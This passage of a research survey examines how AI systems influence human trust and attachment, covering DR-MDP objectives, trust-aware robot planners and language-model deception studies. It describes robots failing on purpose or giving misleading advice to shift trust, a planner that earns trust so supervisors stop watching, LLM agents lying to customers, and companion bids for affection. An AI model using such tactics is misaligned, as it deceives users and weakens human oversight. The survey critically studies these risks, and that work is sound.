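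Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective that takes only the DR-MDP as input can produce the right policy in both cases, because the two cases have the same DR-MDP and so get the same policy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a combined model that starts at random in one story or the other, where any single objective would produce the wrong behavior in at least one of them.

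Carroll and colleagues take seriously the objection that nudging Diana is paternalistic, but the argument needs only one pair of cases that share a structure and deserve different treatment, and it doesn't have to be this pair. A better objection is that the description is incomplete. If it matters that Bob's new beliefs are false, the modeller should include that fact. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly depends on the omission, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and record every such fact in an open-ended setting like social media.

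The same difficulty arises with real people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral preferences shifted from one session to the next, and asks which of their answers an AI should follow. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which training should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which developers might ignore. A later answer may reflect a better-formed view, or the person may not have considered all the information in front of them. Researchers can't tell which from the two sets of answers alone, because they also need to know what caused the change.

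For trust, a modeller can often supply the missing fact. Suppose two assistants win Ines's confidence by catching the same mileage problem, but one gets loan calculations right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If she rates their answers before any mistake comes to light, both cases produce the same DR-MDP. The missing fact is the assistant's success rate, which a developer can measure and add to S.

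Changes in affection are harder to judge. Imagine a widower who wanted to be left alone and now looks forward to talking with the assistant in his care home, and a student whose AI companion keeps demanding proof that she loves it. The two people could have the same scores before and after. To judge their cases, we would want to know who else each person talks to, what each has given up, and whether the AI told them the truth about itself. Even with all these facts, people could still disagree about the widower.

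### Trust that changes only what Ines does

Suppose Ines's trust affects only whether she checks the assistant's loan sums. As with the small loan earlier, an unchecked sum is worth +1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, and a checked sum is worth 0. These values are the same whether she is trusting or wary, so every θ has the same reward function.

Real-time, initial, final, natural-shift and privileged reward then become the same objective, because they differ only in which θ they use to score a step, and here every θ gives the same score. ParetoUD also becomes equivalent to them, because with one reward function an efficient policy is one with the highest expected total. The conflict between the two Bobs can't arise. Under all of these objectives, trust matters only through what Ines does because of it.

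If the assistant gets loan sums right 60% of the time, each sum she accepts unchecked is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average. She accepts them because she thinks the figure is 86%. If the assistant tells her its real record, she starts checking, and it gains 1 point per sum. If the true rate is 95%, each unchecked sum is worth 0.75, and the assistant gains by earning her confidence. The 2022 distance rewarded any rise in trust, but here a rise in trust is rewarded only when relying on the assistant benefits her.

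The result still falls short of calibrated trust. An error in Ines's estimate doesn't lower the score if it leaves her on the correct side of the 80% threshold. If the true rate is 95%, the score is the same whether she believes it is 81% or 100%. The score also doesn't depend on whether the assistant earned her trust honestly. A 95% reliable assistant that gained her trust with a faked customer review would score better than one that took ten exchanges to prove itself. Ruling out the fake review would require a separate rule against deception.

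The 2024 paper reserves θ for whatever affects a person's evaluations. This kind of trust therefore belongs in S, with the listings and the service record, so raising it doesn't count as influence. If a modeller puts it in Θ anyway, constrained real-time reward would treat raising it as influence and forbid the assistant from earning trust that Ines would not have had under inaction, even though Ines and the assistant are the same in both models.

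### Trust that colours her ratings

That result depends on scoring what actually happens to Ines. Developers more often have her ratings, and a trusting person may rate the same answer more highly. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would return if it learned how the person currently evaluates each action. So if trust affects the ratings and the method can't correct for it, a change in trust counts as a change in the reward function.

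Kirk and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences from the perceptions behind their feedback, but this definition does not, because the reward function is whatever the method learns from the feedback.

Here is how Ines would value an unchecked loan sum at different beliefs about the assistant's accuracy:

| Belief about accuracy | Value of an unchecked sum |
|---|---|
| 72.5%, before the mileage catch | −0.375 |
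| 86%, after it | +0.30 |
| 60%, the true rate | −1.00 |

The mileage catch raised the value by 0.675, although it didn't change how much she minds a wrong sum. An assistant trained on these values would score higher by making her more confident.

Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring every step as the person would score it with correct beliefs, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving the person. An unchecked sum would then be worth −1 both before and after the catch, and every θ would share a reward function again. They add that separating beliefs from preferences in this way involves value judgements of its own. The remedy suits loan sums better than goodwill, which has no success rate to check against. And if Baier is right that trust is partly feeling, trust would still colour the person's scores to some extent after every belief had been corrected.

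The 2024 paper finds that making θ part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it still leaves the modeller to choose which θ should do the scoring. If the modeller scores each step with the θ of that moment, they have chosen real-time reward. Otherwise, they still have to specify which θ to use.

Real-time reward is a risky choice when trust makes people generous. In another example from the paper, one reward function scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and a second scores them at 25 and 20. Influence leads to the second function, and inaction leads back to the first. Inaction can stand for a straight answer, influence for flattery, and the two functions for a wary and a trusting user. Both users prefer the straight answer by 5 points, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over three steps with a user who starts out wary, straight answers earn 15 in real-time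 reward, while two rounds of flattery followed by a straight answer earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Final reward does no better. Two straight answers followed by a compliment score 70, because the compliment leaves the user trusting and the trusting user's function scores all three steps.

Real users may not share that preference for straight answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, so flattery may get higher ratings even before it raises their trust.

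Initial reward avoids the flattery but ignores lost trust. Carroll and colleagues model a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait scores well at first but leaves users disillusioned. The paper describes this as eroding their trust and represents it as a change of θ. Under initial reward, the best policy is to show clickbait at every step, because the score always uses the preferences users had before they were let down. Natural-shift reward gives the same policy for the same reason. Both objectives protected natural Bob, while real-time reward turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Here, however, real-time reward favours news until the last step, when losing trust can no longer reduce later rewards.

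### Three messages to Ines

Correcting Ines's beliefs would not necessarily remove her affection. A DR-MDP represents a change in what someone wants as a change in their reward function, and there is some evidence for modelling affection this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that an AI's personality can induce future demand for AI companionship.

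Suppose that at each of three steps the assistant can give plain help, make a bid for affection, or stay silent. Such bids are common in companion apps. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that said they needed their users, called the relationship irreplaceable, and made their love conditional on what the user put in. Some also claimed that only they could truly understand the user. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Participants felt pressure to comfort the companion and to stay.

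Ines starts unattached, and in that state she scores plain help at +1, a bid at −2 and silence at 0. When she is attached, she scores plain help at −1, a bid at +3 and silence at −3. Plain help then feels cold to her, and silence brings the distress at separation that marks attachment. A bid makes her attached at the next step, and the other actions make her unattached.

| Messages | Total by her unattached scores | Total by her attached scores | Real-time reward |
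|---|---|---|---|
| Help, help, help | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Bid, bid, bid | −6 | 9 | 4 |
| Bid, help, help | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Silence throughout | 0 | −9 | 0 |

Real-time reward favours constant bidding over plain help by 4 points to 3. The first bid loses 2 points, but the next two earn 3 each because she now wants them. Final reward favours bidding by 9 to 3. Initial, natural-shift, constrained real-time and myopic reward all favour plain help, but only because she starts unattached. If she had started out attached, initial and myopic reward would both favour bidding.

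The real-time result also depends on comparing points that Ines awards in one state of mind with points she awards in another, and nobody has shown that these share a scale. If her attached scores were half as large, constant bidding would earn −2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 1, and plain help would win. Carroll and colleagues see no way to set the scale by asking people. If natural Bob could raise the score of his objection until it outweighed the believer's pleasure, the believer could raise his own score in reply, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

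Unambiguous desirability avoids that problem, because it compares each reward function only with itself. What it permits depends on what inaction means:

- *Inaction is silence.* The assistant can make one bid in three, as long as it gives plain help the other two times. That policy scores 0 by the unattached function, which equals silence, and 1 by the attached function, far above −9. With two bids, the unattached total is at most −3, so the policy fails.
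- *Inaction is plain help.* The unattached function then sets a standard of 3, and a single bid brings the total down to 0. No bids are allowed.

When silence is the baseline, the attached function never rules out a policy, since no policy scores below −9. Only the unattached function provides any protection, and useful answers can offset its penalty for bids. Two useful answers, worth 1 point each, offset one bid. If each answer were worth 4 points, one answer would offset two bids. A more helpful assistant could therefore be more manipulative and still pass.

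The condition also applies to averages. An assistant that chose a third of its users at random, sent them only bids and gave everyone else plain help would have an unattached total of 0 and an attached total of 1. It would pass just as the single bid does, although a third of its users would have received the treatment that scored −6.

The result is even odder if Ines becomes fond of the assistant without becoming attached, so that silence no longer distresses her and her changed self scores it at 0 instead of −3. With the other numbers unchanged, three plain answers now fail the test, because they total −3 by the fond function and silence totals 0. One bid with two plain answers still passes. A condition meant to guard against influence would therefore accept help with a bid for affection and reject the same help without one. This happens because the fond function scores plain help at −1,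 which counts against the assistant even if Ines never becomes fond of it.

The example has only two states of mind, and plain help returns Ines to the one she started in. Real people remember, so someone who has got over an attachment may judge bids more harshly than someone who was never attached. Suppose this third self scores a bid at −5, plain help at +1 and silence at 0. One bid and two plain answers then total −3, and the policy fails even when inaction means silence. The verdict therefore depends on which future selves the modeller includes. Carroll and colleagues limit the list to cognitive states that some policy could bring about, so an assistant that could cause a painful attachment would also have to be judged by people recovering from one.

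### Preferences about being changed

Ines may score a bid −2 because she finds the message embarrassing, or because she doesn't want to become attached to software. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express the second kind of objection directly. A reward function in a DR-MDP scores actions and outside states, so a person can approve of influence or object to it only through the scores they give to the actions that cause it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions which also score the change from one reward function to another would better capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence. Philosophers and economists call preferences about such changes *meta-preferences*.

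This matters for affection because many of the things that make people fond of someone are pleasant. Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, remembering small things about Ines's father and asking after him. Unattached Ines enjoys this and scores it at +1.5. It makes her attached just as a bid does, and once attached she scores it at +3. Three such messages total 4.5 by her unattached scores, against 3 for plain help, and 9 by her attached scores, against −3 for plain help. Maximising initial reward, which previously meant avoiding bids, now means making her attached. The policy passes even the stricter form of unambiguous desirability, with plain help as inaction. The objectives protected her earlier only because bids were unpleasant. If Ines had firmly decided not to become attached to an assistant, the calculation would not include that decision.

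Carroll and colleagues remark in a footnote that the model could express meta-preferences if the outside state held enough information to work out θ. Ines's unattached reward function could then repair the problem simply by subtracting 2 points for the move into attachment. Three kind messages would total 2.5, so plain help would score higher under initial reward, and the kind messages would fail the strict test. Any deduction above 1.5 would have the same effect. In practice, though, the assistant would have to recognize from the conversation that she was becoming attached, and someone would have to ask her how much she minded.

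Kanwal and Tran put meta-preferences outside the reward function, as limits on which policies the AI may follow. One limit is their cap on how far preferences can move. Another is "inner coherence", which limits how much conflict may build up over time between layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. This could capture something the single scores miss. If Ines opens the app at midnight but also wants to be someone who rings her father instead, the conflict between those layers counts. But the formula measures only the amount of conflict, so an assistant could reduce it either by encouraging her to ring him or by persuading her that messages to an app are just as good.

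Meta-preferences can also change along with the state they are about. Ines may not want to become attached but, once she is, may be just as unwilling to have anyone cure her of it. Each wish belongs to a different θ, so the question of which to follow arises again for meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite George, who argued in 2001 that second-order preferences can still support judgements of welfare as long as they do not change in step with first-order ones. For example, a smoker may want cigarettes more each year but still wish that he didn't. Researchers could find out whether people's views about being attached to an AI change as the attachment grows by asking the same users before, during and after.

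## Robots that plan around human trust

Several years before the DR-MDP, roboticists were building planners that treat a person's trust as something the robot's actions can change. In most of these planners, trust affects only what the person does, such as stepping in or letting the robot carry on, while what the person wants stays fixed. The same was true in Ines's loan calculations, where the objectives that conflicted in Bob's case all coincided. These planners therefore have to find the level of trust at which the person's decisions turn out best. That level can be lower than the person's current one, and in one simulation the best policy was for the robot to reduce trust by failing on purpose.

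### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team scores points for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
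|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants the highest expected score should let the robot take the glass only if they think it is at least 75% likely to succeed. The threshold for the can is 67%. Failing with a bottle loses no points, so the robot can use bottles to show what it can do without risking points.

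The planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, a single number from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates it as it observes outcomes and whether the person steps in. Chen and colleagues call the model a trust-POMDP. They built it using data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after every object.

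One part of the model describes how trust changes. If θ is trust (not the whole cognitive state, as in the DR-MDP) and e is what just happened, then

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

The new trust level is on average αₑ times the old level, plus βₑ, with bell-shaped random variation of size σₑ. Every kind of outcome, such as "robot lifted the can", has its own α, β and σ. In the data, successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more when trust was high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

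The other part links trust to behaviour. The person's trust determines b, their estimate of the chance that the robot will manage this object. The probability that they let it continue is S(b·r_success + (1 − b)·r_failure), where r stands for the scores in the table and S is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A person who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of managing the glass expects −3 points and lets it continue about 5% of the time. A person who puts the chance at 90% expects +1.8 points and lets it continue about 86% of the time.

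The data only modestly favour including trust. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for one that ignored it, and it had more freedom to fit the data because it had an extra coefficient for each kind of object. Chen and colleagues attribute the low log-likelihoods to large differences between people.

The experiments are better evidence that planning around trust is useful. The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust moved the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Among 201 online participants, those working with the trust-POMDP robot stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In a study of 20 people with a real robot, nobody working with the trust-POMDP robot stepped in on the can, and they stepped in 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP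 robot scored significantly higher in both studies.

However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes counting for more, so a robot that starts with the glass and succeeds earns a lot of trust at once. The planner's advantage was that people had already seen the robot succeed by the time it reached for the glass. Because the robot never failed in either study, any increase in trust made people's view of it more accurate.

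### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that breaks the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. At first, the best policy was to reach for the glass immediately, while trust was still low. When the researchers allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, a stranger policy worked best.

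The robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is already low, so the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it take the can, the robot drops the bottles on purpose. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person trusts it so little that they are likely to step in.

The reward table makes deliberate failure attractive because the easy jobs are worth so little compared with the dangerous one. Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, that likelihood would have had to fall by about 38 percentage points.

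Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, while a policy that maximized trust scored −1.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximizing trust can harm performance when robots fail. No human participants faced the deliberate failures, so it is unknown whether people would respond as the model predicts.

Both scores are also below zero. The table gives 0 points whenever the person moves an object, so a person who cleared everything would have scored 0 and beaten both policies. The robot could not choose this because it had to reach for something at every turn. A robot that could take the bottles and the can and leave the glass alone might have scored as much as 2.9. The zero leaves out the person's effort, which makes doing everything by hand look better than it is. Still, the deliberate failures beat maximizing trust, but by the published rewards they did worse than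 having no robot.

Chen and colleagues describe the policy as calibrating trust, which is fair for the glass but not for the bottles, since the person has just watched the robot drop things it could easily have lifted. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the robot will succeed 90% of the time with either object, when the true figures are 100% for bottles and 10% for the glass. The drops bring both estimates down to 40%. The person's error about the glass shrinks from 80 points to 30, but their error about bottles grows from 10 to 60, so the total stays at 90 points, as it would for any single estimate between 10% and 100%. The drops help the team because a broken glass is much worse than a dropped bottle, but they leave the person no better informed about the robot overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modeling several dimensions of trust might be more accurate than modeling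 one.

There is a good case for calling this deception as well. The policy selects the drops for their effect on what the person thinks, which works only if the person takes them for accidents. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose. Someone who discovered the trick would then have reason to distrust the robot's honesty, which the model has no variable for.

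They justify the arm's deliberate failures on the grounds that it cannot speak, whereas human teammates can tell each other what to expect. An AI assistant can tell people this too. If Ines's assistant is unreliable with loans, it could deliberately spoil a comparison of two service records so that she starts checking its work, or it could tell her to check the loans. The warning wouldn't change her accurate beliefs about its document work. The best argument for spoiling the comparison is that she might ignore a warning. If Jones is right that trust limits the conclusions people draw about those they trust, a visible mistake could change her mind when a warning doesn't. But the assistant could then show her one of its real mistakes with loans instead of making one on purpose.

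### When distrust becomes useful

In the table-clearing model, a person who distrusts the robot does the job themselves. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) asked what a planner would do if distrust instead made people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The planner's behavior depends heavily on which assumption is used.

In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site before the person enters and recommends whether to wear heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes extra time, but a threat injures anyone without it. Under the published point values, wearing gear saves 49 points if there is a threat and loses 44 if there is none, so the person should wear it when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

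Guo and colleagues represent trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution is set by two numbers, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and average trust is α/(α + β). Correct advice adds 10 to α, and wrong advice adds 20 to β. If someone starts with α at 100 and β at 50, their average trust is 0.67. One correct recommendation raises it to 0.69, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.59. As experience builds up, each new recommendation changes average trust less.

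The person follows the robot's advice with probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on a less accurate report about the site. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Under the reverse psychology model, a robot that cares only about the mission starts giving advice it expects to be wrong. If trust is 0.33, honest advice leads to the right choice a third of the time and dishonest advice two thirds of the time. The dishonest advice then turns out to be wrong, so trust falls to 0.29 and the next piece of dishonest advice works better. A fully distrusted robot is as useful as a fully trusted one, because the person's behaviour is equally predictable. Failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, so the robot sometimes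 misleads people whose trust is slightly above one half. Guo and colleagues call this manipulation. It doesn't occur in the disuse model. There, a robot does better when people follow its advice, if it expects to be more accurate than the report.

Their solution is a "trust-seeking" reward, which adds a bonus whenever the robot's action increases trust. The bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. The table shows averages over 10,000 runs with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. Mission scores are negative because they add up injuries and time, so a score closer to zero is better.

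| Robot expects a distrustful person to | A distrustful person actually | Reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | does the opposite | mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| do the opposite | does the opposite | with bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
| do the opposite | uses own judgement | mission only | −809 | 0.22 |
| do the opposite | uses own judgement | with bonus | −763 | 0.35 |
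| use own judgement | uses own judgement | mission only | −711 | 0.48 |
| use own judgement | uses own judgement | with bonus | −713 | 0.48 |

If the person really does the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus makes the mission go worse, because honest advice gets them hurt. If the robot is wrong about the person, the bonus recovers about half of the loss caused by the mistaken assumption. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus hardly affects the mission.

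The bonus also reduces manipulation less than it seems to. Trust in this simulation depends only on whether the advice is right. A robot that always advises honestly ends with an average trust of 0.48, while the robot with the bonus ends at 0.35, so it must still be giving misleading advice in many runs. Guo and colleagues find that manipulation remains at the last site, where there is no future trust to gain and almost no bonus.

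A deeper problem is that, outside the simulation, a bonus for trust would reward more than accuracy. Guo and colleagues implement the bonus by rewarding the robot whenever its recommendation matches what is found at the site. This is a bonus for accuracy, and it coincides with a bonus for trust only because nothing else in their model can raise trust. Real people's trust responds to other things. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model with hidden trust states to data from people who supervised a delivery robot. After a failure, long explanations were the most effective way to repair trust, but denial was the most effective way to prevent its loss. A robot rewarded for keeping trust high would therefore have a reason to deny its failures.

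A robot that plans around human trust could also benefit from emotional displays. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a construction robot began at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after it delivered materials and showed a happy face, and fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology with a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, about where it had been before people saw the robot succeed or fail. The apology may have been appropriate, but it was not evidence that the next delivery would go better.

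Rewarding a robot for gaining trust can therefore stop it from seeking distrust but give it a reason to seek unearned trust instead. Rewarding accurate advice directly would avoid this, as long as someone can check the advice. It still wouldn't help the contrary person, who needs to be persuaded to stop doing the opposite of what the robot advises.

### What people assume about a robot's motives

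A robot can also exploit trust without changing anyone's estimate of how often it succeeds. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) defines a trusting person as someone who assumes that a robot's actions directly serve its objective and are not meant to influence anybody. Such a person learns the robot's objective by watching it, so the robot can choose actions that influence what the person learns.

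In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Either can bring up to two plates in a round, but they can't carry at the same time. Each scores a point for every plate on the table at the end and loses points for its own carrying. The loss is the number of plates squared, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's multiplier.

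If the person knew the robot's true cost of carrying plates, the robot would bring two in each round, scoring 2.4 to the person's 4. With a trusting person, the robot does better by bringing one plate and stopping. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, estimating its cost at about 0.43 instead of 0.2, and brings the next two plates. The robot then scores 2.8 and the person 2, and one fewer plate reaches the table. A more suspicious person is not misled if they realize the robot might be trying to mislead them and already have good reason to think its costs are low. But if they have little idea of the robot's costs to begin with, they still end up carrying the plates.

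Misleading someone in this way doesn't always leave them worse off. In another simulation, a robot and a person push a table towards a goal, and the robot begins by pulling it the wrong way. The simulated person concludes that the robot doesn't care much about the goal, and takes over. Both score better than when the robot pushes towards the goal throughout.

Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. The misleading robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get people more involved. People did get more involved, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They were also more mistaken about the robot's goals. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although this was still one of its goals. Their sense that they understood the robot's aims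 fell only slightly, from 5.45 to 5.05, and the change was not significant.

The researchers wanted to stop assistive and rehabilitation robots from doing too much for people, but their method would work just as well for worse purposes. The trust-POMDP doesn't capture the method's effect because its only trust variable is about ability. Ines could know exactly how often her assistant gets loan sums right and still be wrong about why it showed her one lender first. Measuring that error would require a record of what the assistant was optimizing, which she doesn't have.

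### Earning trust and then spending it

A person often works with the same robot on many tasks, so a planner can build trust on early tasks and use it on later ones. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models a supervisor whose map of the world differs from the robot's. The robot can take the route the supervisor expects or the most efficient route on its own map, which looks like a mistake to the supervisor. A supervisor who is watching may stop the robot if they see something odd, but they watch less as their trust in it grows.

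In a demonstration with a Mars rover, trust had four levels, and the chance that the supervisor was watching fell from 100% at the lowest level to 24% at the highest. The best policy was to follow the plan the supervisor expected until trust reached the highest level, then switch to the most efficient plan. Starting from the lowest trust level, this policy had an expected long-run value of −179, compared with −416 for always following the expected plan.

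Zahedi, Verma and colleagues recruited 79 people for a game version with ten rounds. In each round, players could watch the robot or label images for extra points. Those with the trust-aware robot ended with an average trust of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took its lowest-cost route. The combined cost of the robot's plans and the players' watching was also lower with the trust-aware robot than with one that always did what players expected. The researchers excluded anyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, because those players would have seen too little of the robot's behaviour. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who stop checking early, even though the planner's strategy is to get people to stop checking.

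Their model also lets trust rise when the supervisor isn't watching. The supervisor then learns only that the robot finished the job, and trusts it one level more regardless of how it did the work. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues consider complete trust acceptable because they assume that the robot's model of the task is correct. If it might be wrong, they suggest a heavy penalty for failures that nobody is there to stop. An assistant that gets 40% of its loan sums wrong would need that penalty, because Ines can be hurt by errors in the sums she doesn't check.

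Other planners treat trust as a requirement rather than a way to raise a score. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, let designers include conditions on trust in the task. An automated car might have to visit three junctions in order, never let the driver's trust fall to the bottom of a seven-point scale, and arrive with at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or higher. The planner looks for the policy most likely to meet all these conditions. In a test of the approach, 21 people used a driving simulator. These example conditions only set minimums, so they would be met even if the driver trusted the car more than its reliability justified. The same logic could express a maximum, but designers would need to know how reliable the car is to choose one.

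Researchers are still building planners of this kind. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares a long-horizon policy trained by reinforcement learning with a short-horizon one. For most types of simulated worker, the long-horizon policy earned more reward because it kept trust high and the workers kept following its advice. In this setting, trust benefits workers' health as long as the advice is good.

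### Trust dynamics in language-model assistants

Researchers now track users' trust in language models much as roboticists track trust in robots. But nobody seems to have given a chat assistant a planner like that of Chen and colleagues, which would work out which replies bring a user's trust to the most useful level. Recent work mostly measures or simulates how trust changes, or uses simple rules to adapt to a user's trust.

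Some of the measurements fit the robot models. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that people trusted an AI more after longer runs of correct explanations (a correlation of 0.32) and less after longer runs of misleading ones they had detected (−0.28). Others suggest that the models also need to track people's confidence in their own ability. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), that confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn on a seven-point scale as people wrote with a language model, while their trust in the model rose by 0.111. A planner that tracked only trust would miss the loss of confidence, which could make people rely on the assistant even if their trust in it stopped growing.

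*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has the most explicit trust model. It tests whether customer-service agents lie when their company would profit. Before each conversation, the researchers check that the agent knows what the customer is owed. A second language model then plays the customer, with a trust level t between 0 and 1 that determines how readily it checks the agent's claims. A detected lie lowers t by 0.10 + 0.45t, so a customer who starts at 0.85 loses more than half of their trust. An undetected lie raises t by 0.01, and an uneventful honest round raises it by 0.10t(1 − t).

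Under that rule, an undetected lie adds more trust than an uneventful honest round when t is above about 0.89. An agent that earned points for trust would have reason to avoid only the lies it expected customers to catch. This result depends on numbers the researchers chose, and they warn against reading their results as estimates of human trust.

The study tested 18 models. Without any instruction to lie, some almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about half of the cases where the customer was owed something. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the rate of lying stayed near 38% whether the customer's trust started low or high, so these models showed no sign of saving their lies for trusting customers, as a planner might. Trusting customers still suffered more from the lies. When trust started high rather than low, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about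 18% to 58%, and detection fell from 72% to 32%. This difference is largely built into the simulation, because the simulated customers check less when they trust more.

Some simulations that developers use to train and test models now track trust too. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervising language model keeps a trust score from −1 to 1 for an AI assistant over a long series of tasks, based mainly on the assistant's honesty. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains language models on simulated users whose state includes their current trust in the assistant and what raised or lowered it. Developers could easily turn either score into a reward for gaining trust, though neither is one by itself.

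*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) describes an honest alternative to dropping bottles. Participants answered 30 questions with an AI's help and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct answers, compared with 40% otherwise.

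Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when the person's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy in those cases from 58.4% to 67.8%, counting only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. People accepted fewer wrong answers when their trust was high and rejected fewer right ones when it was low. Forcing them to wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

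The assistant gave people something to think about when they were likely to stop thinking, and let their trust follow from the results. It did not have to pretend to be worse than it was. One tested intervention was less honest and did not help. When trust was low, a message said that the AI was thinking for ten seconds, although it was doing no extra reasoning.

Even the honest version involves some steering, because the assistant chooses which reasons to show based on what it is meant to counteract. This version also treats high trust as a problem whether or not the AI deserves it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's reliability instead, and telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, similarly recommend that AI agents explain their abilities and limits before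 first use and track users' trust through their behaviour.

Trust is difficult to track through behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to report their trust directly, and when they tried to estimate it from the interactions instead, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported trust. No method was good at detecting very high or very low trust, which is when an assistant would need to act. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, an advantage for estimating trust that few assistants have.

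Affection would be even harder to plan around than trust, and these planners have no variable for it. Chen and colleagues assume that trust depends mainly on the robot's perceived ability, and Guo and colleagues describe their trust model as primarily about ability, so both can update trust after each success or failure. But someone might grow fond of an assistant because it remembered her father's operation, or after a month of chats in which nothing succeeded or failed. A rule for updating affection would have to start from observations of how people grow fond of an assistant.

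## How attachment to an AI changes in experiments

People who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot nearly every day for a month came to miss it more but enjoy it less, so a model of how people grow fond of an AI needs more than one number to represent affection. Experiments on companion apps complicate the model further, because some messages keep people talking without making them enjoy the conversation or feel closer to the AI.

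### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user by using a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it writes. They chose this over written instructions such as "be warm" because a user can counter those by asking the chatbot to behave differently. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. The model seeks a relationship strongly at λ = 1, behaves as usual at 0, and avoids one at −1. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a chat, the steered model hardly changed, even at somewhat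 higher strengths than the trials used. Models given only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers then ran two trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. In one, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In the other, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 were still taking part at the end. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned which of five values of λ a person got, whether the person discussed their own emotional life or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

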